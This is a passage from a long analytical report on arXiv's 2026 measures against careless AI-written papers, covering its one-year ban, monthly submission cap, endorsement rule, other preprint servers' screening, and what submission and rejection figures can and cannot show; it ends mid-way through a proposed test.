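arXiv allows AI translation, and free translation software clinched the decision, Feder reported in *Physics Today*. Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial advisory council at the time, told authors to check the results because AI translation was "good but not good enough". On the blog idrissi.eu, a mathematician called the rule "effectively a soft ban on non-English scientific publishing" and complained that arXiv was dismissive about the quality of translations.

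The burden is greatest for authors whose English is too weak to check a translation. Since May they have also risked a ban if they post a translation that still contains a chatbot's remarks.

### What leads to a one-year ban

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, announced the ban on 14 May 2026, posting on the social network X. He chaired arXiv's computer science section at the time, and by October he chaired the editorial advisory council. Dietterich (2026) wrote that arXiv would penalise authors when there was "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked what an LLM had written for them.

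Dietterich gave two kinds of evidence, hallucinated references and LLM comments left in the paper, such as "would you like me to make any changes?" after a summary. 404 Media also quoted his example of a table with a note to replace the illustrative data with real numbers from the experiment. He reasoned that authors who miss such obvious faults have probably missed others, so readers can't trust anything in the paper.

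arXiv doesn't have to prove that the paper's results are false or that AI wrote most of it. A researcher who has an LLM draft every paragraph, reports this and checks the text carefully is within the rules. A researcher who writes every paragraph by hand and pastes in an unchecked reference list from a chatbot can lose access for a year.

A case can start with arXiv's detection algorithm, which picks out suspect papers, or with a reader's Code of Conduct complaint about a paper that is already public, according to CERN Courier. A moderator then documents the problem, and the section's chair has to confirm it before arXiv imposes the penalty, Dietterich told 404 Media in an email that Slashdot quoted. He also said that a single offence is enough and that authors can appeal. Moderators consider the appeals, according to Nature, so volunteers from the same group may both build a case and hear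 the appeal.

The second person's confirmation matters most for references. A chatbot's leftover question is easy to see, but showing that a cited paper doesn't exist takes work, because searches miss some real papers. A real title with the wrong year may be a human mistake. An author may also have copied a false reference from another published paper, which is careless but doesn't prove that they used an LLM.

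### Why arXiv added a penalty

arXiv's authors were already responsible for everything in their papers, and arXiv already penalised breaches of its code of conduct. Until recently it had no standard penalty for careless use of AI, Dietterich told Nature, and it was publicising the new one as a deterrent.

Sigurðsson gave a further reason in a post quoted by the blog Economist Writing Every Day. He wrote that some of the papers arXiv rejects are "really really egregious" and that the extra consequences are largely meant to stop novices and bad actors from "trying repeatedly". With rejection alone, repeated attempts can succeed even if moderators catch most bad papers. If they reject 80% of a certain kind, someone who sends five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one through. If the first rejection brought a ban, the chance would be only 20%, because the first paper would have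 to pass. The real effect is smaller, since many bad papers don't meet the standard for a ban.

The ban also applies to people whom arXiv endorsed long ago, however senior they are, so it reaches authors whom endorsement no longer checks.

### What happens after the year

Dietterich and Sigurðsson describe the next stage differently. Dietterich announced that a "reputable peer-reviewed venue" must accept each later paper before the author can post it on arXiv. He mentioned no exceptions or end date.

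Sigurðsson gave CERN Courier a milder version in July. A suspended author can ask for reinstatement after the year. "In a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv will then ask for peer-reviewed work. The restriction typically ends after three such papers. 4gravitons (2026), a physics blog that supported the ban, had described the condition in May as a kind of probation covering the next few papers.

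For someone who publishes two peer-reviewed papers a year, Sigurðsson's condition would last about a year and a half after the suspension, while Dietterich's would be permanent. Under a permanent condition, a machine learning researcher would have to wait for a conference's decision before posting each paper, while competitors posted theirs months earlier.

Sigurðsson's account is probably the better guide to what arXiv does, because it is later and more detailed, and as scientific director he is responsible for more than one section. Dietterich was summarising a policy in a short post and may have left out the qualifications. But "typically" and "a number of cases" still leave a suspended author unsure what to expect.

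### Co-authors and large collaborations

Because everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it, the ban can affect a co-author who never looked at the reference list. Times Higher Education reported that some scholars thought a year was too harsh for a first offence. The ban is harshest for people early in their careers. A doctoral student who ran the experiments while a colleague wrote the introduction could be unable to post anything to arXiv during the year they are looking for a job.

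arXiv makes some allowances. It holds co-authors jointly responsible only if they agreed to be on the paper, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier, and the author of a fabricated paper may have added names without asking. He called this major misconduct and said it would generally lead arXiv to refer the case to the institutions concerned.

arXiv would also not suspend thousands of physicists over one paper from a large collaboration. It would leave the collaboration to find the member who posted without clearance and to impose the main penalty. arXiv would still inspect that person's submissions closely and might suspend them too. Sigurðsson said there had been several cases of members bypassing their collaboration's internal checks. There had also been cases in which people with no connection to a collaboration had put its name on a paper without telling it.

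These allowances do little for a team of 15, which probably has no formal clearance procedure but is large enough that most members will assume somebody else checked the references. The members can protect themselves without much work by splitting the references between them. If the paper has 60, each person has to look up four.

### Whether arXiv can enforce the ban

In May, Times Higher Education described the ban as "welcome but unenforceable" in the headline of its report. Anna Abalkina, who researches academic fraud, welcomed the ban. She said that research has many rules but few ways of enforcing them, and that the ban was aimed mainly at paper mills.

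That aim may be hard to achieve. Dietterich told Nature that some of the AI-generated material comes from paper mills, but the names on a mill's paper belong to its customers. If arXiv bans a customer, the mill can sell another paper to someone else. The ban would hurt the mill only if it deterred other customers.

Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubted that arXiv could apply the penalty at the necessary scale. He pointed out that, by Zhao and colleagues' estimates, authors post thousands of papers with hallucinated references on arXiv every year. Staff would have to decide each case and answer the appeals. For example, if 5,000 cases a year each took an hour and a half, including appeals, the work would take 7,500 hours, or about four full-time posts out of arXiv's total staff of 27.

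Richardson argued that authors would have little reason to change their behaviour if arXiv pursued only a few cases. A 1% chance of a year's ban amounts to an average loss of less than four days' access per careless paper. A ban also brings embarrassment and the peer-review condition, which matter a great deal to an established researcher but much less to somebody who wanted only one arXiv paper for a CV. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with invented references tended to have senior authors with fewer earlier publications, so the threat may be weakest for the people most likely to offend.

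Selective enforcement would work better if a few people caused much of the trouble. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature that he had "informal evidence" that a small number of people seemed to generate a substantial portion of the AI slop. If so, arXiv could remove many bad papers by pursuing repeat offenders first. But invented references are spread thinly over many papers, so a few hundred bans would probably not eliminate most of these references.

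Natalie Khalil, whose company Reviewer 3 sells AI help with peer review, had a different objection. She told *Nature* that arXiv was treating a symptom, because banned researchers would carry on elsewhere. Dietterich answered that the existence of other outlets doesn't justify letting irresponsible work onto arXiv. That is right for arXiv's own readers, but Khalil's point is stronger for science as a whole, and Dietterich agreed that platforms need to work together.

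A more serious limit is that a careless author can easily avoid the ban. The Next Web noted that the rule won't catch fabricated data, plausible but wrong claims or fluent papers with no scientific content. An author can use software to confirm that every reference exists and to delete any chatbot comments, then submit the paper otherwise unchanged.

arXiv could look for subtler signs, but its tools go out of date quickly. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there was no shortage of possible tools. The difficulty lay in testing them and putting them into service, especially since AI systems change and users adapt to whatever arXiv does.

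### How the submission cap works

Since 1 October 2026 each submitter has been able to send arXiv two papers per calendar month and have three active at once. The cap applies to all submitters and all subjects, so a senior professor gets the same allowance as a newcomer. Avasthi reports further details from arXiv's answers to common questions:

- Rejected papers count towards the two.
- Papers that the author withdraws before arXiv announces them do not count.
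- A paper counts only against the person who submits it, and arXiv advises co-authors to agree on who that will be.
- arXiv tells people with conference deadlines to plan carefully, so a deadline does not earn an extra submission.

telescoper (2026), an astronomy blog, could not tell from the same answers whether a revised version of an existing paper counts.

The limit of three active papers matters when moderators put papers on hold. "Active" presumably means that arXiv has neither announced nor rejected the paper. If an author submits two papers in October and moderators put both on hold, the author can submit one more in November but can't submit a second until arXiv has announced or rejected one of the three.

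The cap also slows down an author who gets endorsed on the strength of one sound paper and then submits AI-generated ones. Such an author could previously have tried to post ten in a week, but ten would now take five months, which would give moderators time to notice a pattern.

### arXiv's reasons for the cap

Boboris explains that before AI, the time it took to write a paper naturally limited how many one person could submit. Moderators used their own discretion to slow down the few people who far exceeded that limit, according to Gault (2026), who reported on the cap for 404 Media. AI tools have made the natural limit unclear, and arXiv has replaced the moderators' discretion with a fixed monthly cap.

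arXiv complains of three kinds of paper in particular. Some are thin, with a very narrow scope. Others are "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several articles. The third kind is dense text written by AI. The cap gives authors a reason to put the slices back together, because one thorough paper uses one submission and four slices use two months' allowance.

Gault quotes a statement about the cap in which Dietterich said that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers "for days or weeks". A rough calculation makes the claim about moderators' time plausible. *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) puts the number of moderators at about 300. At one minute each, a first look at the 40,363 submissions of September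 2026 would take about 670 hours, or an average of a little over two hours per moderator for the month, although the real workload is spread much less evenly. If a tenth of the papers needed another half hour each, that would add about 2,000 hours. So a minority of doubtful papers could easily take most of the moderators' time.

It also explains why rejected papers count. If they didn't, an author could keep sending bad papers all month and use up the time the cap is supposed to save.

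Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap", meant to last while arXiv works out good practice for authors with advanced AI tools and improves its own moderation. But as Avasthi points out, arXiv set no test for ending it beyond a promise to monitor and adjust. Without an end date, the cap could easily become permanent, particularly if better moderation tools take years to arrive.

### The way around it through co-authors

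Each paper counts only against the submitter's monthly cap, so a group can take turns submitting. telescoper expects large collaborations to do this, and Avasthi says it would work just as well for a paper mill. Five endorsed co-authors can submit ten papers a month between them, or 120 a year.

If 1,000 people had each sent six papers in September, limiting them to two each would have removed 4,000 submissions, about 10% of the month's total. If each of them had one endorsed co-author with an unused allowance, the reduction would have been only 2,000. With two such co-authors each, there would have been no reduction. The cap also has no effect on growth from more people submitting one or two papers each. In October, the cap's first month, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

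Endorsement makes this way around the cap harder, because each additional submitter must be endorsed in the subject area. A mill cannot just open new accounts with university addresses, as it might have done in 2025. But co-authors of earlier arXiv papers qualify automatically if they claim those papers and have an institutional email, so a group that already has papers on arXiv can add submitters without asking anyone outside the group.

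The same combination can hurt an honest research group. Since January, an advisor has been able to submit papers written with new students so that the students don't have to find an endorser. If four students finish their papers at the same time, the advisor can now submit only two that month. Once arXiv has announced those two papers, the students who co-wrote them can claim them and submit later papers under their own allowances. The other two students have to find an endorser or wait for the next month.

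### Whether the cap slows science

Avasthi mainly objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to its moderators' hours. She argues that researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can get from a question to a result in days, but "human bandwidth" now determines how much reaches the public record each month. She says the fastest researchers reach the limit first, and that they are often the ones who most ought to be working in the open.

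The cap limits what a person can post on arXiv, not how much research they can do. Each person can submit two papers a month, or 24 a year, and their co-authors can submit others. Avasthi gives the example of a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work. If one person submits all three, the third must wait until the start of the next month. The delay could matter if a rival is about to post the same result, because arXiv's date stamp helps to settle who was first, but a colleague with an endorsement could submit the third paper the same day. A student who wants to post several thesis chapters as sole author has no co-author to submit the extra ones.

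Cutts defends the cap by arguing that publishing more papers is not the same as making progress. She compares it to a pen-pal app that deliberately delays messages according to distance. She took more care over her letters when she couldn't send a quick correction. Researchers may respond to the cap in the same way and submit only their best work, as arXiv hopes. But the analogy fits a researcher who writes too hastily better than one who has finished three good papers.

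Avasthi disputes that small papers are a problem. A single figure with its data, or a failed experiment, can save another laboratory months of work, and she thinks preprint servers exist so that authors can decide when such things are worth sharing. arXiv asks for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared", which sounds to her like a journal. But posting on arXiv now brings credit. In computer science, a complete paper there can be a "status-conferring accomplishment" in itself, Richardson told Times Higher Education. People therefore have a reason to post fragments whether or not they are useful to anyone. A separate section for short notes and negative results might let authors share them without giving them the standing of full papers.

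She also thinks the cap targets the wrong people, and that if a small share of authors causes the strain, arXiv should restrict them. She says submissions to its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while other categories doubled. Gault gives the sixfold figure for computer science as a whole, which can't be right because Elazar and Antoniak's totals imply roughly 8,700 computer science papers a month in 2024, and six times that would exceed everything arXiv received in September 2026. The growth is therefore concentrated in a much smaller part of arXiv than Gault suggests, which strengthens the case for a limit by category.

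Avasthi would replace the cap with a system in which software does much of the checking. Authors would link their claims to raw data, code and records of what their AI tools did, and papers that did this would go through quickly. Software would also test whether the methods support the conclusions and whether the statistics can be recomputed from the data. ScienceAlert also suggested, in an article about the ban, that dealing with AI slop may involve using more AI.

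These checks would help against fabricated results. They would do less about thin papers, because an AI agent that runs a trivial analysis on real data leaves a genuine record of it. They also don't suit theoretical papers with no data. And arXiv would have to build and maintain the software, which Sigurðsson described as the real difficulty.

A cap is crude, but arXiv was able to introduce it immediately, and applying it takes no judgement about anyone's work. The old discretionary limits were more targeted, but a moderator had to decide that a particular person was submitting too much. arXiv could get some of the benefits of both by basing the allowance on an author's record. Someone whose last ten papers passed without a query takes little of moderators' time and could have a higher limit, while someone with several recent rejections could have a lower one. Newcomers, who have no record,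 would need a standard allowance like the current two.

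## How other preprint servers check authors and papers

arXiv makes most newcomers find an established author who will vouch for them. Six other well-known servers rely on different checks. bioRxiv covers biology, medRxiv medicine, engrXiv engineering, PsyArXiv psychology and SocArXiv the social sciences, while SSRN began in social science and now takes papers from many fields. They check who the author is, have someone look at each paper, or do both. All six tightened or restated their rules in 2025 or 2026, as AI-written and other low-quality papers became more common.

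### Affiliation and identity

bioRxiv and medRxiv, which the nonprofit openRxiv runs, are stricter than arXiv about affiliation. Every author must be a verifiable human being and belong to an organisation that the servers can turn to if someone alleges fraud or misconduct, according to openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026). arXiv used to treat a university address as a sign of research training, and it turned out to be a poor one. openRxiv wants an affiliation so that an employer can investigate if something goes wrong. A hospital administrator with no training in biology still has an employer who can do that, so the flaw in arXiv's email check matters less at bioRxiv.

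The two policies burden different people. A doctoral student in biology who has never posted on arXiv needs an endorser there, but can meet bioRxiv's condition by being at a university, so bioRxiv is a good alternative. An independent researcher can post on arXiv if someone endorses them, but may not be able to use bioRxiv, because openRxiv mentions no exception for people without an affiliation.

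VeriXiv, a server for research funded by the Gates Foundation, still often checks affiliation through an institutional email address and a profile on an official website, according to Gates Open Research. At least one author must also have Gates funding, and the authors must supply the grant number, so an old alumni email account is not enough to qualify.

SocArXiv checks identity without requiring an affiliation. Its *Moderation Policy*, revised in October 2025, normally requires the person submitting a paper to have a public profile on ORCID, the registry of researcher identifiers. The name on the profile must match the one on the paper and on the submitter's account, and SocArXiv doesn't allow pseudonyms. Moderators also search the web to see whether somebody else has claimed the work.

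Anyone, including a scammer, can open an ORCID account for free in a few minutes. For an honest newcomer, that is much faster than spending weeks writing to possible endorsers. A consistent identity also makes it easier to see that one person has sent twenty papers, and to ban that person.

engrXiv's identity checks mainly affect authors without an institution. Many of the suspect papers came from self-described independent researchers who "may or may not be real people", according to engrXiv's *AI slop* (2025). engrXiv warned that it might ask such authors for more proof of identity. It was reluctant to restrict them because it doesn't believe good engineering research happens only in universities.

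SSRN requires every author's name and affiliation, but email addresses only "if available", according to its help page *What do I need to get started*. It advises in *How do I add authors to my submission?* that papers with full author information have a better chance of appearing.

None of these checks measures a paper's quality. A professor with a real ORCID can still submit a survey that a chatbot wrote, so all six servers also screen the papers.

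### People who look at each paper

bioRxiv (2022) described a procedure with two steps. Staff with scientific and editorial experience check that the submission is complete, on topic and a suitable type of article, and software looks for plagiarism. A volunteer who leads a research group then considers whether the paper is biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. This typically took 24 to 48 hours. At medRxiv the volunteers were clinicians and other health professionals, and authors of clinical trials had to give a trial ID, according to medRxiv (2022).

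bioRxiv accepted only research articles with data, and no narrative reviews. It therefore already excluded a kind of paper that arXiv's computer science section restricted only in October 2025.

openRxiv said in October 2026 that its staff still make the final decision, with advice from the volunteers and several automated tools. Staff may decline a paper that has many fabricated references or a discussion section written entirely by AI. They may also limit how often an author can submit, but openRxiv, unlike arXiv, has not set a fixed monthly limit.

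PsyArXiv had to change more. *AI Content is Tainting Preprints* (Price, 2025) cites a *Nature* report describing PsyArXiv as one of many servers struggling with suspicious submissions. Until August 2025, PsyArXiv posted papers immediately and moderated them afterwards. Each paper received a DOI, a permanent identifier that the server pays for, so even a withdrawn paper left a web page behind. On 19 August, PsyArXiv began moderating papers before posting them. It also hid existing papers that nobody had yet checked, and its volunteers expected clearing the backlog to take three to four weeks. An honest author could lose access to a preprint that was already public, perhaps in the middle of a job application.

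SocArXiv's moderators also ran short of time. In November 2025 it stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months, to ease the pressure and to write a policy, according to its director (Cohen 2026). The *AI Policy* (2026) lets authors use AI for translation, copy-editing and data analysis if they disclose it, but not to write whole paragraphs that they use verbatim. Moderators look for warning signs such as grand theories with "fanciful equations", or papers in many short sections with bullet points. Cohen wrote that they would "not defer to automated systems". The policy still allows assessment by machine, so Cohen seems to mean that moderators may use software but will make the decisions themselves.

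The ban on verbatim AI text discourages disclosure, because an author who admits that a chatbot wrote three paragraphs has admitted breaking the rules, while one who hides it gets through unless a moderator notices. SSRN's rule gives authors less reason to lie. According to *What is SSRN's Policy on the Use of Generative AI by Authors?*, SSRN requires authors to disclose any material use of AI and prohibits passing off AI content as original human scholarship.

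SSRN has a Research Integrity Team that works with subject experts. The team looks for problems such as falsified data, manipulated images, false claims of authorship and papers from paper mills, according to *How has research integrity impacted preprints on SSRN?*. SSRN doesn't tell authors in detail why a paper failed. This makes it harder for a paper mill to repair a fake and try again, but it also leaves an honest newcomer unsure what to fix. SocArXiv's moderators give a reason, and the author can fix the problem and resubmit.

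SSRN and arXiv also take opposite approaches to published papers. arXiv's computer science section now requires proof of peer review before it accepts a survey. By April 2026, SSRN had stopped posting finished, peer-reviewed studies in computer science, engineering, health care and the life sciences. SSRN's *Can I submit a previously published paper to SSRN?* blames a rise in AI-generated submissions and predatory publishers, which charge authors for publication with little or no real review. An acceptance letter is only as reliable as the journal that issued it, so arXiv's moderators still have to judge the journal.

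engrXiv shows what human screening costs a small server. It adapted its rules from SocArXiv's, as engrXiv's *AI Policy* acknowledges, and holds suspect papers for longer. In September 2026 it was still looking for volunteers. engrXiv's *Call for Volunteer Moderators* (2026) sets the minimum at a bachelor's degree in engineering or a related field, or equivalent professional experience, whereas arXiv's moderators have the highest degree in their subject. More people can therefore help, but a recent graduate may find it hard to tell an unusual paper on fluid dynamics from a meaningless one.

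### Automated screening

Software can check every paper. Singh reports that Ginsparg's prototype detectors, which look for signs such as bullet-point structure and machine translation, are meant to pick out the papers that a person should read more closely.

An invented example shows why triage is safer than automatic rejection. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers are bad, and that a detector flags 80 of those and 45 (5%) of the 900 sound ones. Moderators then have to read only the 125 flagged papers closely, nearly two thirds of which are bad. Automatic rejection would also reject the 45 sound ones.

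Now suppose authors learn what the detector looks for, and it catches only 40 of the bad papers. Moderators would get 85 flagged papers, more than half of them sound, and 60 bad papers would go through without a closer look. The software would still be running as designed, so the server's staff might not notice the change unless they regularly checked a sample of the papers it had let through.

Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that such tools have a "short useful lifetime". Testing a tool before using it takes up part of that lifetime. Some of the clues are also easy to remove. Both Ginsparg's software and SocArXiv's moderators look for bullet points, which an author can avoid by asking a chatbot to write in continuous paragraphs. SocArXiv's policy says that LLMs will probably absorb its rules as training data and then help people comply with the letter of them.

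Another reason traces of translation have become a worse clue is that arXiv now requires full papers in English and allows AI translation. A detector that looks for machine translation would flag people who are following arXiv's rule.

### Four methods compared

| Method | Cost to the server | Cost to honest newcomers | How people can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching by a known author | Low, since other authors do the work | High for people without contacts | Ask many endorsers, or send bad papers after the first good one |
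| Verified identity | Low | Low, unless the server also requires an affiliation | Open a false profile, or submit bad work under a real name |
| Human screening of each paper | High, and it grows with submissions | Delays and some wrong rejections | Make the paper good enough to survive a quick look |
| Automated screening | Low per paper, but high to test and update | Extra delay when the software is wrong | Revise the text until it no longer shows the signs |

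Vouching takes little work partly because it happens rarely. Based on Wang's figures, arXiv gets about 1,100 first-time submitters a week, while it received 26,000 submissions in September 2025, or about 6,000 a week. Checking each new person once therefore takes roughly a fifth as many decisions as checking every paper. It also shifts work to newcomers and endorsers, so the total effort for researchers is greater than arXiv's own workload suggests.

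Human screening spreads the burden more evenly, because a professor's paper waits in the same queue as a student's. But it can still hurt newcomers. The Publication Plan's *What does the future hold for preprints* (2025) lists slower access to new research and the exclusion of disadvantaged researchers among the possible harms of heavier moderation, and engrXiv said it expected its closer checks to catch some legitimate work. bioRxiv, medRxiv, engrXiv and SocArXiv do let rejected authors appeal, which newcomers can't do when endorsers ignore them.

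Identity checks are weak alone but make other controls work better. For example, arXiv's one-year ban depends on recognising a banned author who comes back. That author could try to register again with a second email address. They would need a new endorsement, but an endorser who sees only a name and a manuscript may not know about the ban. Requiring a free ORCID account wouldn't prevent this, since the same person could open another. Checking an official document, such as a passport, would be much harder to evade, but it would cost more and might deter people who don't want to share one with a preprint server.

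### What the published figures cannot compare

It would help to know which method lets the fewest bad papers through. The servers' rejection figures look as if they might answer this, but each one counts something different:

| Server | Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| engrXiv | 2025 | Roughly half of submissions | Papers declined after moderators became stricter |
| bioRxiv | 2022 | About 5% of submissions | Papers that failed any of its criteria |
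| bioRxiv and medRxiv | August 2025 | More than 10 a day, out of about 7,000 submissions a month | Formulaic papers that might be AI-generated |
| arXiv | August 2025 | Roughly 2% of submissions | Papers rejected as products of AI, paper mills or both |

Ten papers a day is about 300 a month, or a little over 4% of what bioRxiv and medRxiv received. That is twice arXiv's 2%, but it doesn't mean that biologists send twice as much AI text, because "formulaic" is a looser description than "product of AI or a paper mill" and arXiv rejects many papers for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues' data on invented references imply that arXiv rejected very roughly 6 to 11% of all submissions in the same month.

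engrXiv's figures are hard to interpret even without a comparison. engrXiv reported that the number of posted preprints rose from about 640 in 2024 to nearly 1,200 in 2025, but the description of its own chart calls the 1,200 "submissions". If they were posted papers and moderators declined half of everything all year, engrXiv must have received about 2,400. If they were submissions, it posted only about 600, which may be no more than the year before. The August report of a rise from 60 submissions a month to nearly 200 doesn't settle the matter, because the surge had begun only a few months earlier. engrXiv also attributed part of the growth to its greater visibility, so AI-generated spam was not the only cause.

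The figures also don't show that endorsement or affiliation rules keep AI papers away. In October 2026, openRxiv said that its servers had not yet had the "kind of deluge" that others were experiencing. Its affiliation rule may be one reason, but bioRxiv also asks for data, and people with new theories in physics or cosmology have little reason to submit them to a biology server.

Preprint servers moderate papers in widely different ways. A study based on interviews with 14 representatives of 13 servers found that moderation depended on local, disciplinary and organisational circumstances, according to a review on PREreview. Servers may also count rejections differently, since one may record a paper returned for correction as rejected and another may record it as delayed. If the author resubmits the paper, it may count as two submissions.

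Zhao and colleagues used the same method to estimate the rate of invented references on several servers, so the rates can be compared. SSRN's team checks for improper citation, yet its estimated rate for 2025 was almost five times arXiv's and about nine times bioRxiv's. This is reason to doubt that SSRN's screening was working well at the time, although it may have added some of its checks since then. SSRN may also have received far more papers with invented references. A fair comparison of screening would also need rejected manuscripts from SSRN and bioRxiv, like those that Zhao and colleagues had from arXiv.

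## Submissions and rejections after the rule

Comparing arXiv's figures from before and after 21 January 2026 avoids the problem that different servers count different things. But arXiv has released little about its rejections since then, and two accounts from people who run it seem to conflict. Its submission totals are more precise, but they reveal little about the endorsement rule's effect.

### Two accounts of rejections

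In an interview published on 16 May 2026, Jones asked Morrisett whether the rule was helping. Morrisett answered that it "seems to have reduced the numbers we're rejecting", but he gave no figures.

Morrisett may have been relying on early data. He also told Jones that arXiv had added 64,000 articles in the year to date, after 284,000 in 2025. At the 2025 pace of about 23,700 a month, arXiv would have reached 64,000 in late March, or earlier if the pace had increased. He also said that arXiv would pass three million articles "this year". It already had 2,983,243 on 12 March, according to *Monthly Submissions*, and at the 2025 pace it would have added the remaining 16,757 in about three weeks. His article figures therefore seem to date from March, although the interview also covers events in May.

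If his impression of rejections was equally old, it covered only about two months of the new rule. The rule probably looked more effective in those months than it was. A newcomer who needs four weeks to find an endorser can't submit during that time, so arXiv at first receives fewer papers from newcomers, good and bad, even if all of them eventually find an endorser.

In July, CERN Courier reported that rejection rates had climbed, and that the number of papers put on hold for a closer look had climbed even faster. Sigurðsson told the magazine that the extra cases had put staff and volunteers under heavy strain.

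Morrisett referred to the number of rejections and CERN Courier to the rate, but this difference doesn't explain the conflict, because if submissions and the rejection rate both rise, the number of rejections must rise too. Both accounts can be right only if they cover different periods. CERN Courier doesn't say when the climb started, and it may have begun in 2023, when the rejection rate first rose sharply. A short dip in early 2026 would be compatible with a climb over that longer period.

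Rough estimates show how such a dip could appear and then vanish. Data on rejected manuscripts from Zhao and colleagues suggest that arXiv was rejecting 1,500 to 3,000 papers a month in late summer 2025. Wang's figures suggest that the rule kept away about 150 first-time submitters a week, or 650 a month. Assuming each would have submitted one paper and moderators would have rejected half of them, the rule prevented about 325 rejections a month, a cut of 11 to 22%. Morrisett could well have noticed a change of that size.

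arXiv received 55% more submissions in September 2026 than a year earlier. At a constant rejection rate, that growth alone would add roughly 800 to 1,700 rejections a month, far more than the rule prevented. So the rule may have helped even though moderators received more bad papers than before.

The figures for papers on hold also need care, because the number would rise with submissions even if moderators held the same share as before, but they do show where the extra work is. Most authors would not have noticed the strain, since the delay between submission and announcement for papers that arXiv posted showed no sustained increase up to July 2026. In most categories, the typical paper took one working day.

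Rejections can fall because tired moderators miss more bad papers, so a drop would not prove that the rule worked. Better detection software can also raise the rejection rate without any change in the papers submitted.

### Submissions kept growing

| Month | Submissions | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 20,569 | |
| September 2025 | About 26,000 | +26% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | +55% |
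| October 2026 | 42,152 | About +52% (estimate) |

The yearly growth rate roughly doubled, even though the rule was in force for more than eight of the twelve months to September 2026.

That September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris. That is about 330 for each of arXiv's 27 staff, or 15 per working day, if moderators handled none of them. Boboris gives no earlier count, so it isn't clear whether tickets grew faster than papers. The endorsement rule may have added some tickets, because newcomers who can't find an endorser can write to arXiv's support staff for help, as the researcher who wrote *Open Letter* did.

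The artificial intelligence category grew sixfold, as 闻乐 (2026) also reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, but it started from a small base. arXiv's monthly total rose 1.96-fold from September 2024 to September 2026, so the other categories together must have grown somewhat less than that. If they grew by 80%, the AI category went from about 800 papers a month to 4,800 and accounted for a fifth of arXiv's growth. If they grew by 70%, it accounted for about a third. In both cases, most of the additional papers were in other categories.

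telescoper, the astronomy blog, attributes most of the growth to AI, which makes it easy to "flood the arXiv with boilerplate papers". Boboris is more cautious, writing that AI tools are "helping drive" the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. The totals fit both views, because they do not distinguish a boilerplate paper from a sound one that its author finished sooner.

### The first month of the cap

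Times Higher Education reported a record 42,152 submissions for October 2026, the cap's first month, 4% more than in September. October has one more day, so the daily average rose only 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360.

October also tends to be busy. *Article statistics for 2025*, arXiv's monthly count of computer science papers, shows 12,840 in September 2025 and 13,732 in October, up 7% and the highest figure of the year. If submissions to all of arXiv also rose 7%, there were about 27,800 in October 2025. The October 2026 total would then be 52% higher, only slightly below September's growth of 55%.

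The same pattern would have meant about 43,200 submissions in October 2026, roughly 1,000 more than arXiv received. This 2% gap is far too small to show that the cap prevented or delayed papers, because monthly counts vary much more than that without any new rule. Computer science papers, for example, rose by 27% from April to May 2025.

If the cap were holding back many papers, its effect should have been strongest in the first month. arXiv announced it on the day it took effect, so authors could not rush out papers in September. Someone with six finished papers on 1 October could submit two that month, two in November and two in December, so papers delayed in October would add to the later totals. The limit of three active papers had existed since 2024, according to 闻乐, so only the monthly limit was new. October's record suggests that the monthly limit affected few people, or that many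 of those affected had co-authors submit for them.

"Prolific" authors told Times Higher Education that their output could be explained. One innocent explanation is that the head of a large laboratory may be named on every paper the group writes. That person can appear on 20 papers in a month without submitting any of them, and the cap applies only to submitters. A ranking of the names that appear most often on arXiv would therefore not show whom the cap restricts. Each paper's abstract page names its submitter, so researchers could count papers by submitter instead.

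### Why the totals cannot isolate the rule

The rule affects too few people to change total submissions much. arXiv received about 14,400 more submissions in September 2026 than in September 2025, while the rule, judging by Wang's figures, appears to have kept away about 650 first-time submitters a month. Turning away every newcomer, about 4,800 people a month, would have offset only a third of that rise, assuming one paper each. Established authors can still post in their usual fields as before, and Boboris reports that submissions per author have risen sharply.

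The total may also leave out the rule's main benefit, which is stopping papers that moderators would have rejected. If the monthly figures exclude rejected papers, as arXiv's running total seems to, the rule lowers them only by keeping out papers that moderators would have accepted. In that case, a drop in submissions after January would look like success but reflect the rule's harm.

A paper that never gets an endorsement may not appear in any published count. Its author has begun a submission but can't complete it, so arXiv neither receives the paper nor rejects it.

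Other changes overlap with the rule, and some affect the figures in opposite ways. Better AI tools increase the number of papers, but they may also lower the rejection rate by making bad papers look sound. The one-year ban announced in May may deter careless authors, while closer checks for invented references and leftover chatbot comments raise rejections. Morrisett's interview appeared two days after that announcement, so the ban can hardly explain the reduction he described, though it could have affected the rates that CERN Courier reported in July. The October cap came too late to affect either account, but it will complicate later comparisons.

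An earlier restriction shows how easily monthly counts can mislead about a rule's effect. arXiv restricted computer science reviews and position papers on 31 October 2025. *Article statistics for 2025* reports that the number of computer science papers fell by 17% the next month, from 13,732 to 11,386. Even if the restriction had eliminated every review and position paper, it would explain less than half of the drop, because arXiv posted only about 1,000 of them a month in 2025, by Elazar and Antoniak's count.

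arXiv posted 649 statistics papers in January 2026, 809 in February and 922 in March, according to *Article statistics for 2026* (2026). This 42% rise just after the January rule took effect doesn't mean that the rule failed. Computer science papers rose by 40% over the same months of 2025, when a university email address was still enough for most newcomers to be endorsed.

### A test using first-time authors

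A better test would count only first-time authors in each field and compare mathematics with the rest of arXiv. Mathematics changed first, so for some weeks between December 2025 and 21 January 2026 its newcomers could no longer rely on an institutional email alone, while most newcomers elsewhere still could. Both groups had the same AI tools and the same holidays, and neither yet faced the ban or the cap.

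The other fields show what would probably have happened in mathematics without the change:

expected number in mathematics = number before × (other fields after ÷ other fields before).

arXiv would need to apply this to both submissions and rejections. Suppose that papers by first-time authors fell by 5% in the other fields because of the holidays, and that rejections of such papers fell by the same proportion. Invented figures for mathematics, each covering a period of the same length, might then look like this:

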